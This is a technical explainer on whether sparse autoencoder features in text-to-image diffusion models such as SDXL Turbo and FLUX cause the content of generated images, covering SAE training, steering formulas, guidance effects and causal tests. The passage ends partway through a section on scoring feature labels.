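# Do sparse autoencoder features cause what appears in images from text-to-image models?

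## What is a sparse autoencoder feature in a text-to-image model?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, its larger successor SDXL, FLUX and SANA. Their developers have published the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can record the models' activations, the numbers computed between prompt and picture. Activations come as long vectors whose individual entries rarely stand for anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few components chosen from thousands. Researchers call these components features, and many of them match something recognisable, such as tiger texture or a party background. It is harder to tell whether such a feature helps to produce the tiger or only accompanies it,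 and the answer depends on how these models build a picture.

### From noise to image

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, which has two parts. The first, an ordinary, non-sparse autoencoder, compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and can turn a latent back into pixels. At a compression factor of eight, a 256 by 256 colour image becomes a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position. The second part, the denoiser, works only on the latent. According to *Generative Models* (2026), nearly all large image and video generators now run in a latent space of this kind.

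To train the denoiser, developers take the latent of a real image, mix random noise into it and have the network predict the noise from the mixture. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $t$ is its noise level, $c$ is the encoded prompt, $\epsilon$ is the true noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of that noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, applies the denoiser, removes part of the predicted noise and feeds the cleaner latent back in. Each pass is called a denoising step, and the models that Rombach and colleagues wanted to speed up needed 25 to 1,000 of them. A random seed fixes the noise, so the same seed, prompt and settings produce the same image.

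The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Inside the denoiser, each image position then supplies a query vector, and each token supplies a key and a value:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The dot product of a position's query with a token's key gives a score for that pair. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights that sum to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. So with the prompt "a tiger in the snow", one part of the grid can receive mostly the value vector for "tiger" and another part mostly the one for "snow".

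Many models strengthen the prompt's influence further with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced as a way to trade variety for image quality. During training the developers now and then replace the conditioning (a class label in the original work, a prompt in text-to-image models) with an empty placeholder, and the same network thereby learns to denoise with and without it. At generation time the sampler runs the network both ways at every step and combines the two predictions:

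$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z)$$

In classifier-free guidance, the guided prediction is the prediction with the prompt plus $w$ times the difference the prompt makes (the prediction with the prompt minus the prediction without it). Some papers write it as the prediction without the prompt plus $s$ times the same difference, where $s = 1 + w$. Each denoising step therefore has two sets of activations, one with the prompt and one without, which complicates editing them.

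### U-Nets, diffusion transformers and one-step models

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion and SDXL is a U-Net. It shrinks the grid in stages along a down-sampling path to a narrow bottleneck, then enlarges it again along an up-sampling path. Convolutions do much of the computation. They combine each position with its neighbours, so locality is built into the architecture. At some stages, transformer blocks sit between the convolutions. These blocks contain cross-attention to the prompt and self-attention, through which image positions exchange information. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with a second text encoder and a U-Net three times the size of those in earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, mainly because of extra attention blocks.

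A diffusion transformer (DiT) drops the convolutions. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, cut the latent into square patches, turned each patch into a token and passed the sequence through a stack of identical transformer blocks. With patches of two by two, a 32 by 32 latent gives 256 tokens. The blocks don't encode which patches are adjacent, so the network learns all spatial structure from data, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out, with the help of a position code that the first layer adds to each token. Peebles and Xie's model took class labels, but later ones take text. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) contrasts PixArt-α, which keeps cross-attention, with MMDiT, which uses joint attention, where text and image tokens attend to each other. FLUX also uses joint attention, so it has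 no cross-attention block for an SAE to work on.

Most of the early SAE work on images concerns SDXL Turbo, a U-Net model distilled from SDXL, which means it learned to reproduce in one to four steps what the slower model does in many. In *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023) trained a copy of SDXL with two losses. The first fell when a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, classified the copy's images as real. For the second, they added noise to the copy's output, used a frozen diffusion model to remove it, and penalised the distance between the copy's output and the denoised version. The resulting model does not need classifier-free guidance.

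When SDXL Turbo runs in one step, every activation has exactly one value per image, which makes this about the simplest setting for tracing cause and effect. But SDXL Turbo only supports images up to 512 pixels across, and in multi-step use the sampler adds fresh noise between steps, which *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) describes as a significant change to the model's behaviour. Results from the one-step model need a separate check before being extended to ordinary diffusion models.

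### Why a single neuron is hard to read

It is often hard to understand such a network by examining one neuron, or entry of an activation vector, at a time, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active for several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a vision model that is active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text, among other things.

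The usual explanation is superposition. A vector with $d$ entries can have only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. One known bound guarantees at least $\exp(d\epsilon^2/8)$ unit vectors with no dot product above $\epsilon$. For 1,280 entries, the width of the SDXL Turbo activations discussed below, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, that is about 1.8 million. A network can thus give each concept its own direction and store far more concepts than it has neurons. Nearly perpendicular directions overlap slightly, so the concepts interfere with one another, but this does little harm as long as few are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data do this when the features are sparse enough, for instance by storing five features in two dimensions. On this account, a single neuron takes part in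 many directions, so increasing its value moves the activation slightly towards several unrelated concepts.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about any given large model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves establish superposition, and that methods like the SAE can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Finding many interpretable features is therefore weak evidence that the network itself stores information in those units.

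### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to recover the directions. Its encoder takes an activation vector $h$ and produces a list $s$ of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$s = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W^{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}})\big)$$

$$h' = W^{\text{dec}} s + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are learned during training. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. If $k$ is 10, the rebuilt vector $h'$ is the offset plus ten decoder directions, each multiplied by its activation. The reconstruction error is the difference between $h$ and $h'$.

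Earlier SAEs had no such cut-off and were instead trained with a loss that included a penalty on the sum of the activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) preferred TopK for their work on language models at OpenAI, partly because the penalty pushes all activations towards zero, including those that should be large, and partly because TopK lets researchers set the number of active features directly. They also tried to reduce the number of "dead" features, which stop activating altogether and are a problem in large dictionaries. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of features died in their tests. Adding a loss term that trains dead features to model the reconstruction error helped reduce this to 7 per cent in their largest SAE.

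The loss penalizes errors in reconstructing the activations, and TopK enforces sparsity. Neither uses the finished image, so the dictionary can include a direction because it recurs in the activations, whether or not the rest of the network uses it.

### The SDXL Turbo dictionaries

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, were the first to train SAEs on the internal activations of a text-to-image diffusion model, and much of the later evidence builds on their set-up. SDXL Turbo's U-Net has eleven transformer blocks with cross-attention. The team deleted each block's contribution in turn, checked the effect on images from five prompts, and chose the four blocks whose removal seemed to matter most. The blocks' names, down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1, show whether they are in the U-Net's downsampling path, bottleneck or upsampling path.

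A block of this kind does not replace its input. It computes an update and adds it:

$$D^{\text{out}}_{ij} = D^{\text{in}}_{ij} + \Delta D_{ij}$$

The SAE works only on the update $\Delta D_{ij}$, where $i$ and $j$ give the position on the grid. The team wanted to study what a single block contributes, and the running total $D^{\text{out}}$ also includes the contributions of all earlier blocks. In the four chosen blocks the grid is 16 by 16, so one image yields 256 update vectors per block, and each position corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels in a 512-pixel image.

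The same SAE encodes each of its block's 256 positions separately, so every feature has 256 activations per image, most of them zero. Arranged on the grid, these activations form the feature's spatial activation map, which researchers enlarge and place over the image as a heat map. The map for a suit-button feature should light up where the buttons are, but the match need not be exact, because self-attention lets the update at one position depend on the whole image. Some features seem to respond to location itself. One in mid.0, for example, is mostly active along the image border. The blocks' inputs do contain location information, since simple linear classifiers could recover a position's coordinates from them with at least 95 per cent accuracy.

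Surkov and colleagues collected training data by running SDXL Turbo in one-step mode on 1.5 million prompts from LAION-COCO, a dataset of synthetic image captions. Each image has 256 positions, so this gave 384 million vectors for each block. Each dictionary has 5,120 features, four times the length of the update vector, and the team reports no dead features.

Readers tend to lump together experiments that use different values of $k$. The early case studies, which picture individual features such as tiger texture, use SAEs with $k = 10$, while the quantitative benchmark in the same paper uses $k = 160$. With ten active features, the SAE captures 74 per cent of the variance of the updates in down.2.1 but only 59 per cent in mid.0, so the features leave out a good deal of what a block contributes. Raising $k$ to 160 captures more but makes the descriptions sixteen times as long. The SAEs are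 also trained separately and have separate dictionaries, so feature 4977 in one need not resemble feature 4977 in another. On EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the project's public demonstration page, even the benchmark examples come from a $k = 10$ SAE.

*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) still trains SAEs on the updates from four cross-attention blocks in SDXL Turbo. For multi-step models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, it collects updates from several denoising steps. FLUX has no cross-attention blocks, so Surkov and colleagues trained a dictionary of 12,288 features, with $k = 20$, on the change that layer 18 makes to the image tokens.

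### Readable features and the images that activate them

A new feature has only a number and a direction. To find out what it might mean, Surkov and colleagues average its activation map over all positions, rank the generated images by that average and look at examples from the top 5 per cent. For feature 0 of down.2.1, the examples include a file folder and a pair of blue folders with dividers. For feature 1 of the same block, they include kitchens and bars with stools. The team also tested whether images that share a feature are alike, using CLIP, an image-text model that can score the similarity of two pictures. Images that share a strongly active down.2.1 feature have an average similarity of 0.76, against 0.57 for random pairs and 0.89 for images from the same prompt.

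A label based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe this as an "illusion" of interpretability in language models. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" but inactive for most other uses of "stop", yet the explanation "the word stop" still received a high score.

A larger problem is that even a perfectly labeled feature may not cause the content its label describes. The prompt about two blue folders influences the feature, but it also influences the picture through ten other cross-attention blocks. Those blocks could produce the folders while the feature merely responds to their mention in the prompt. The top-activating images show that the feature and the content are correlated, but they would look the same whether the feature causes the folders to appear or has no effect.

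In a case study by Surkov and colleagues, some features that were easy to interpret had little effect on the image. They took a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party and examined the nine most active features in each block. In mid.0, eight of the nine were interpretable, including one for necks and neckwear and one for people in the background, but strengthening or weakening the features mostly changed the image very little. In up.0.0, six of the nine had the effect that their top images suggested. The features for pavilions and for the right-hand part of the image did not, and nobody could have predicted the pavilion exception from that feature's top images. The team suspects that up.0.0 features often need to be combined with suitable features from other blocks to influence the image, so a weak effect in one test does not prove that a feature has no effect.

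## How is a feature switched on or off while an image is being made?

To test whether a feature such as the pavilion one affects the picture, researchers generate an image twice with the same prompt, starting noise and settings, and change the feature in only one of the runs, which they call an intervention. Their code pauses the denoiser at the chosen block, alters the activation, and then lets the remaining layers run with their weights unchanged. Because the two runs would otherwise produce the same image, any difference between the pictures comes from the intervention. Interpreting that difference requires knowing exactly what the code added or removed, which varies considerably between published experiments.

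### Adding a feature to part of the image

In the simplest intervention, Surkov and colleagues add a feature's decoder direction to the update that a block computes:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\,\mathbf{f}_\rho$$

Here $\Delta D_{ij}$ is the update at grid position $(i,j)$, $\mathbf{f}_\rho$ is the decoder direction of feature $\rho$, and $A_{ij}$ sets how much of it to add at that position. A negative value subtracts the feature. Usually $A = \alpha M$, where $M$ is a spatial mask that is 1 at the chosen positions and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is the intervention strength. All the decoder directions have length one, so $\alpha$ is also the length of the added vector. The formula does not include the feature's current activation, so an experimenter can add tiger texture to a pirate's face, where the feature would normally be inactive.

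Users can try this in the team's web app, SAEPaint. They generate an image, pick a feature and paint over a region, and the app turns the brush strokes into a mask and generates the image again. In one demonstration, the team applied several up.0.1 features in turn, each to its own painted area at a strength of 240. This changed the textures in those areas with little effect on the rest of the image. A version for the multi-step SDXL model also lets users choose the denoising steps at which to apply the feature, which strongly affects the result. Surkov and colleagues use the app's start page to suggest features such as "evil" and "cartoon" in down.2.1 and "fur" in up.0.1, and to warn that some brushes do not work well on some images.

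The mask limits where the vector enters the network, but the vector's effects can spread further because later convolutions and self-attention layers mix information between positions. The mask is also too coarse to outline something as thin as a whisker, since each grid position covers 32 by 32 pixels.

The values in $A$ can also come from another image. For their benchmark, Surkov and colleagues generated images of a pig and a bunny from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, and recorded which features were active on each animal. They then generated the bunny again while adding pig features and subtracting bunny features. Where they could not carry over the exact positions, they averaged a feature's activation over the source region and used that average throughout the target region.

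The team changed the procedure for FLUX. They trained the SAE on layer 18 but added the direction to the output of every layer from 18 onwards, because this gave high-quality results. Each layer passes on its input together with its own update, so the additions accumulate. The resulting images are evidence that the direction can steer FLUX, but they don't show what the feature does at layer 18 alone.

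### Scaling a feature that is already active

A second intervention uses the feature's own activation in place of a painted mask:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \beta\, S^{\rho}_{ij}\,\mathbf{f}_\rho$$

$S^{\rho}_{ij}$ is the activation of feature $\rho$ at position $(i,j)$, and $\beta$ is a factor the experimenter chooses. An active feature already contributes $S^{\rho}_{ij}\mathbf{f}_\rho$ to the SAE's reconstruction of the update, so the edit brings its total contribution to $(1+\beta)S^{\rho}_{ij}\mathbf{f}_\rho$. Setting $\beta = 1$ doubles the contribution, and setting $\beta = -1$ removes it. The edit has no effect at positions where the feature is inactive.

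In the case study of the sloth at the barbecue, Surkov and colleagues used values of 6 and −6, which multiplied each feature's contribution by 7 or −5. They describe the −6 setting as turning features off, but a value of −1 is what would remove the contribution. The −6 setting makes it strongly negative, which an SAE with a ReLU never does because its activations can't fall below zero. One of the down.2.1 features was active on the chains of lights behind the sloth, and the lights vanished at −6. This shows the effect of pushing the model away from the feature's direction, but the result at −1 would be needed to show what the model would have drawn without the feature.

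### One feature on an empty prompt

Both of these interventions leave the block's other features in place, so the result depends partly on them. To look at a feature by itself, the team gave SDXL Turbo an empty prompt and replaced the block's whole update with a single direction:

$$D^{\text{out}\prime}_{ij} = D^{\text{in}}_{ij} + \gamma\, k\, \mu_\rho\, \mathbf{f}_\rho$$

$D^{\text{in}}_{ij}$ is the block's input, which passes through unchanged. The multiplier $\mu_\rho$ is the feature's average activation when it is active, measured over a sample of 50,000 examples. The factor $k$, the SAE's limit on active features, compensates for the contributions of the missing features. The factor $\gamma$ adjusts the strength, and the published images use values of 0.5, 1 and 2. The model is far from its normal state when $k = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, because every position on the grid receives ten times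 the feature's average activation.

The feature acts alone in only one block, and all the other blocks still run. With the seed that the team used, an empty prompt produces something like a painting of nature in greens and browns, and this background can show through in the result. The advantage of using an empty prompt is that if party decorations appear, for example, the text can't have put them there. The images for down.2.1 often contain things related to the feature, while those for up.0.0 are abstract and hard to interpret.

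### Why researchers edit the activation directly

Surkov and colleagues edit the activation directly, rather than encoding it with the SAE, changing one number in the resulting code and decoding it. Decoding would also discard the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. To measure the effect of this reconstruction error, they replaced a block's updates with their reconstructions while leaving every feature unchanged. They compared the images using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, where 0 means no difference. With $k = 10$, the average was 0.26 for down.2.1 and 0.15 for up.0.1. The team considers these differences minor, but edits directly to keep reconstruction error from affecting the results.

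The down.2.1 SAE captured the largest share of variance of the four, but its reconstructions changed the pictures most, so capturing more of the variance in the activations doesn't guarantee a more faithful image. SAEs for Stable Diffusion 1.4 lost more of the variance. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs for three blocks and three points in the denoising process. With $k = 10$, the SAEs for the prompted pass captured only 37 to 58 per cent of the variance.

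A small invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that the activation is $(2, 1, 0.3)$ and that the SAE has two features, with decoder directions $\mathbf{f}_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $\mathbf{f}_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Both have an activation of 1.25, and the decoder's offset is zero. The reconstruction is then

$$1.25\,(1, 0, 0) + 1.25\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2, 1, 0)$$

and the reconstruction error is $(0, 0, 0.3)$. To remove the second feature directly, we subtract $1.25\,\mathbf{f}_2 = (0.75, 1, 0)$ from the activation and get $(1.25, 0, 0.3)$. If we instead set the second feature to zero in the code and decode, we get $(1.25, 0, 0)$. The 0.3 has gone, although it had nothing to do with the feature we wanted to remove. If a later layer uses the third entry, the picture may change for that reason alone.

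Because the decoder is linear, changing a feature's activation, decoding and adding back the reconstruction error gives the same result as adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activation. The model's activation is $h = h' + e$, where $h'$ is the reconstruction and $e$ is the error. Changing one feature's activation by $a$ and decoding gives $h' + a\mathbf{f}$, where $\mathbf{f}$ is the feature's direction. Adding the error back gives $h' + a\mathbf{f} + e = h + a\mathbf{f}$. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a study of vision encoders (networks that analyse images rather than generate them), also relies on this linearity. It amplifies the active features, decodes them and subtracts the ordinary reconstruction, which cancels the decoder's offset and leaves only the change in the features.

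Direct editing may not remove a concept completely. If the SAE did not capture part of what the model uses to represent a tiger, that part stays in the activation when someone subtracts the tiger feature.

Neither method solves the problem of overlapping directions. In the example, removing the second feature lowers the projection of the activation on $\mathbf{f}_1$ from 2 to 1.25. The dot product of the two directions is 0.6, so removing 1.25 units of one takes $1.25 \times 0.6 = 0.75$ from the projection on the other. A later layer that reads along $\mathbf{f}_1$ would receive a weaker signal. The projection on $\mathbf{f}_2$ falls from 2 to 0.75, not to zero, because the first feature still points partly in that direction. An edit that changes only one feature in the SAE's code can therefore also change the activation along other features' directions, and the rest of the network receives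 only the activation.

### A mismatch between two published equations

Translating an edit of the code into an edit of the activation is easy to get wrong. Tinaz and colleagues wanted to confine an object, such as a bee, to one quarter of the image. They took all the features whose labels included the object, and described the edit as setting each one's activation to $\beta$ inside the chosen region $S$ and to zero outside it:

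$$\tilde{Z}_{ij,c} = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } (i,j) \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$Z_{ij,c}$ is the original activation of feature $c$ at the position. Because decoding would lose the reconstruction error, they then gave a direct edit, which they present as equivalent:

$$\tilde{\Delta}_{ij} = \begin{cases} \Delta_{ij} + \beta \sum_c \mathbf{f}_c & \text{if } (i,j) \in S \\ \Delta_{ij} - \sum_c \mathbf{f}_c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

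As printed, the two are not equivalent. To bring an activation from $Z$ to $\beta$, one has to add the difference between them, and to bring it to zero, one has to subtract all of $Z$. The direct edit that matches the first equation is

$$\tilde{\Delta}_{ij} = \begin{cases} \Delta_{ij} + \sum_c (\beta - Z_{ij,c})\,\mathbf{f}_c & \text{if } (i,j) \in S \\ \Delta_{ij} - \sum_c Z_{ij,c}\,\mathbf{f}_c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

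Inside the region, the printed version adds $\beta$ to the existing activation, which makes little difference when $\beta$ is large. Outside the region, it subtracts one unit of every direction, whatever the activation. A bee feature with an activation of 5 would drop only to 4, and a feature with an activation of 0, as most have at most positions, would drop to −1. If the experiments followed the printed formula, they did not switch the bee off in the other three quarters, and any success in moving it probably came more from the strong addition in the chosen quarter.

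### How strong should the intervention be?

A strength given as a fixed number doesn't carry over well from one image to the next, though it is the easiest kind to report. Surkov and colleagues applied an ear feature in SDXL at a strength of 5 on a picture of a pirate and 3 on a picture of a cat. The length of the activation vectors also varies, so adding the same vector can have a slight effect in one place and spoil the picture in another.

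Tinaz and colleagues found that one value of $\beta$ did not work well for different objects, and so scaled it by the norm of the local code:

$$\beta_{ij} = \beta\,\lVert Z_{ij} \rVert$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared feature activations at that position. If only two features are active there, with activations of 3 and 4, the norm is 5, and a $\beta$ of 2 becomes an effective strength of 10. Positions with strongly active features therefore receive a larger push. For changes of style, which apply to the whole image, the team also divided by the sum of the norms over all positions:

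$$\tilde{\beta}_{ij} = \beta\,\frac{\lVert Z_{ij} \rVert}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert Z_{ij} \rVert}$$

Here $\beta$ is a total divided among the positions. The team intervened in the U-Net's middle block, which has an 8 by 8 grid, so a $\beta$ of 8 averages 0.125 per position. For moving objects early in denoising, they report a $\beta$ of 4,000, which according to the printed formula multiplies the full local norm. The two values are on different scales, so they don't show that moving an object takes 500 times as much force as changing a style.

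Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, took their yardstick from the activations themselves. They worked with diffusion transformers, including SANA, and edited the output of a transformer block:

$$h^{\text{new}}_p = h_p + \rho\,R(t)\,M_p\,u$$

In this formula, $h_p$ is the activation of image token $p$ at the current denoising step $t$, and $M_p$ is the spatial mask, which comes from running a segmentation model on the unedited image. $\rho$ now stands for the strength, and $u$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. $R(t)$ is the typical length (root mean square) of an activation vector at the same block and step, measured beforehand on a fixed set of unedited images. At a strength of 0.15, the added vector is therefore 15 per cent as long as a typical activation. If $R(t)$ were 200 at one step and 100 at another, the added vectors would have lengths of 30 and 15.

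This makes the strength easier to compare between features and between steps than a fixed number does. It also takes account of the whole activation, whereas the code norm leaves out whatever the SAE failed to capture. But $R(t)$ is the same for every position in every image, so it doesn't adjust for positions where the activation is unusually large or small. The direction sometimes needs adjusting too. Some SAEs are trained on activations that have gone through layer normalisation, which centres and rescales each vector. For these SAEs, Xu and colleagues subtracted the average of the decoder direction's entries before adding the direction.

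None of these rules determines the final strength. Xu and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each test case and reported the one that most increased SigLIP similarity, an image-text model's score for how well the masked region matches the requested description. Their results show a feature's effect at the best strength, chosen after seeing the outcomes, so a user who has to choose in advance should expect a smaller effect.

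*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) compares methods at the same amount of visible change, so a method can't score higher simply by applying a stronger edit. At each edit strength, the researchers measured the gain in similarity to the target prompt and the LPIPS distance from the unedited image. They then compared the gains at distances of 0.15 and 0.25.

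### Guidance and the tiger-texture feature

The formulas so far assume one activation to edit at each step, as in SDXL Turbo. The base SDXL model uses classifier-free guidance, which makes one pass with the prompt and one without it, so an experimenter has to decide what to do with each.

Surkov and colleagues had this problem with feature 4977 of up.0.1, which they call "tiger texture" in the paper and "tiger stripes" in the demo. When they added it to both passes, no tiger texture was visible, even at twice the strength they used for the alternatives. Adding it only to the pass with the prompt worked, but adding it to that pass and subtracting it from the other worked best and became their standard procedure for SDXL.

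A rough calculation, which is an illustration and does not come from the paper, suggests why. Take the guidance formula written with the factor $s = 1 + w$, where $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_u$ are the predictions with and without the prompt:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_u + s\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$$

Suppose that adding the feature to either pass shifts that pass's prediction by the same amount, $\delta$, and that subtracting it shifts the prediction by $-\delta$. Substituting these shifts into the formula gives the following results.

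| Edit | Shift in the guided prediction | With $s = 7.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Add to both passes | $\delta$ | $\delta$ |
| Add to the prompted pass only | $s\delta$ | $7.5\delta$ |
| Add to the prompted pass, subtract from the other | $(2s-1)\delta$ | $14\delta$ |

When the feature is edited in both passes, its effect cancels out of the difference that guidance amplifies, leaving a shift of only $\delta$. Guidance still fully amplifies the prompt's influence. Doubling the edit's strength raises the shift to $2\delta$, still well below the $7.5\delta$ from editing one pass at the original strength. This agrees with what the team saw, but the calculation holds only for small edits within one denoising step. In practice, the two passes have different activations and may not respond equally, and each step changes the input to the next.

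Other papers use different conventions. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* edits the prompted pass at every step and leaves the other pass unchanged, as does *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026), which works on generated sound. The method in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) is closer to adding and subtracting, although its SAE works on Stable Diffusion's text encoder, not the denoiser. The method strengthens a feature in the encoded prompt and uses guidance to steer the text input of the opposing pass away from that feature.

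These choices make it risky to compare strengths across models. By the same rough calculation, at $s = 7.5$, a strength of 1 with opposite signs in the two passes has as much effect as a strength of 14 in a model without guidance. A striking picture from guided SDXL is good evidence that a direction can change the image, but much weaker evidence of how much the feature contributes at its ordinary activation.

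Tinaz and colleagues needed very large strengths early in the denoising process. They suspect that information bypasses their edit through the U-Net's skip connections, which carry activations from the down-sampling path straight to the up-sampling path, and through the unprompted pass used for guidance. The skip connections are a plausible route, since they go around the bottleneck, where the edited block sits. The calculation above gives less support to the second route, because leaving the unprompted pass unedited makes the shift larger than editing both passes alike. But that calculation is a first-order estimate, and it may not hold for an edit with a strength of 4,000.

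## When does a feature count as a cause of what appears in the image?

The causal effect of an intervention is the difference between the edited image and the one that the model generates from the same prompt, noise and settings without the edit. To put a number on it, researchers need a score $m$ that they can compute for any image, such as its CLIP similarity to the word "tiger":

$$\tau = m(I_{\text{edited}}) - m(I_{\text{original}})$$

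For example, if the similarity rises from 0.18 to 0.26, the effect is 0.08. We can measure this effect on a single image by running both versions, whereas a doctor has to compare groups of patients because each patient either takes a drug or does not. But the effect on one image is weak evidence about others, so a claim about prompts in general requires averaging $\tau$ over many prompts and random seeds.

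A feature's measured effect also depends on the score used. A feature that moves a tiger from the left of the image to the right may not change the image's similarity to the word "tiger", so an effect of zero on one score does not show that the feature has no effect on the image.

The size of the edit changes the question being asked. Removing a feature's own contribution tests what it did in this particular image, whereas a large push tests what its direction can do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a study of language models, stresses that a measured effect belongs to one specified intervention. For a small edit $\Delta$ to an activation $h$, the effect on a score $F$ is approximately

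$$F(h + \Delta) - F(h) \approx \Delta^\top \nabla F(h)$$

where the gradient $\nabla F(h)$ lists how fast the score changes with each entry of the activation. With a large edit, the gradient itself changes along the way and the approximation can fail. In the study's tests, the typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside the span of the activations that the researchers had observed, so it pushed the model into states that ordinary prompts had not produced.

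### Four claims about one feature

Someone who says that a feature causes tiger texture may mean any of four things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the feature changes the image | Strengthen or weaken it and compare the two images | The images look the same |
| The change matches the feature's label | Compare what changed with the label | The picture turns blue, or the tiger's pose changes |
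| Adding the feature is enough to produce the content | Add it where neither the prompt nor the image contains the content | No stripes appear |
| Removing the feature takes the content away | Subtract it from an image that has the content | The stripes remain |

A strong enough push in almost any direction will alter the image, so it is easier to show that a feature changes the image than to show that the change matches the feature's label. For a match, the right content has to change while the rest of the image stays roughly as it was. Researchers therefore tend to measure both the intended change and how much the image changes overall. The benchmark by Surkov and colleagues uses CLIP similarity to the target prompt for the first and LPIPS distance from the original image for the second. *CASL* (2026), which aligns the features of an SAE on U-Net activations with concepts that people defined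 in advance, uses a single number, the "Editing Precision Ratio", to measure how specific an edit is to the intended concept and how well it preserves unrelated attributes.

Adding a feature and removing it can lead to different conclusions about whether it is a cause. Suppose two blocks each supply stripes. Adding the stripe feature in one block may be enough to put stripes on a pirate's face, but removing it from a picture of a tiger may change nothing, because the other block still supplies the stripes. The opposite can happen with a feature for suit buttons. Removing it might take the buttons off a jacket, while adding it to a picture of an empty field might do nothing, because there is no jacket to put them on.

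All four claims are relative to a model, a site in the network, a denoising step, a prompt and an intervention strength. In one example, Xu and colleagues use a single feature to steer a dress towards red. Doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 did not bring the dress any closer to the description, but it nearly doubled the change outside the dress, so the feature was a much less selective cause at the higher strength.

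Surkov and colleagues also tested whether features work on prompts that do not already activate them, by switching some on for prompts about a colourful model, a dog with a ball and a classroom. They applied each feature to the whole image, which they considered a poor test for up.0.1 because features in that block usually act locally. If an up.0.1 feature failed this test, the cause could be where it was applied rather than the feature itself.

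### Specificity, sensitivity and causality

Surkov and colleagues judge their features by three properties taken from earlier work on language models. A feature is specific if the images that activate it have something in common, and sensitive if it activates in the contexts where it should. It is causal if changing it changes the output in the expected way.

Here, "specificity" refers to how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, which is closer to what statisticians call precision. In medicine, the word means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly identifies as healthy.

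Specificity and sensitivity depend only on when a feature is active. Researchers can measure both without intervening on the feature, so neither can show that the feature causes anything to appear in the image.

To measure specificity, the team took ten random images from the top 5 per cent for each feature and averaged the CLIP similarity of all the pairs. Images from the same prompt score 0.89 on this measure. The team also scored individual neurons and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), which are the directions along which activations vary most.

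| Units in down.2.1 | Mean similarity of activating images |
|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.76 |
| Neurons | 0.65 |
| PCA, first 50 components | 0.66 |
| PCA, first 100 components | 0.64 |
| PCA, first 500 components | 0.61 |
| PCA, all components | 0.58 |
| Random images | 0.57 |

In CLIP similarity, the SAE features score about 60 per cent of the way from random images to images from the same prompt, compared with about 25 per cent for neurons. Because CLIP compares whole pictures, the score is probably too low for features that respond to a small detail, such as a collar, in otherwise different scenes.

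High specificity does not guarantee a strong effect. Features in mid.0 have a specificity of 0.70, close to the 0.73 of features in up.0.1. But strengthening mid.0 features with a $\beta$ of 5 changed the pixels only a fifth to a third as much as strengthening features in down.2.1 did.

### Scoring the labels for down.2.1

Testing whether a feature's effect matches its label requires a label. Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, write one for each feature. They showed it, in order, five images in which the feature was inactive, a series in which the activation rose step by step, and the five images with the highest average activation. They also supplied copies of the activating images that faded out regions with little or no activation. GPT-4o had to explain its reasoning and then name the common element in no more than 15 words.

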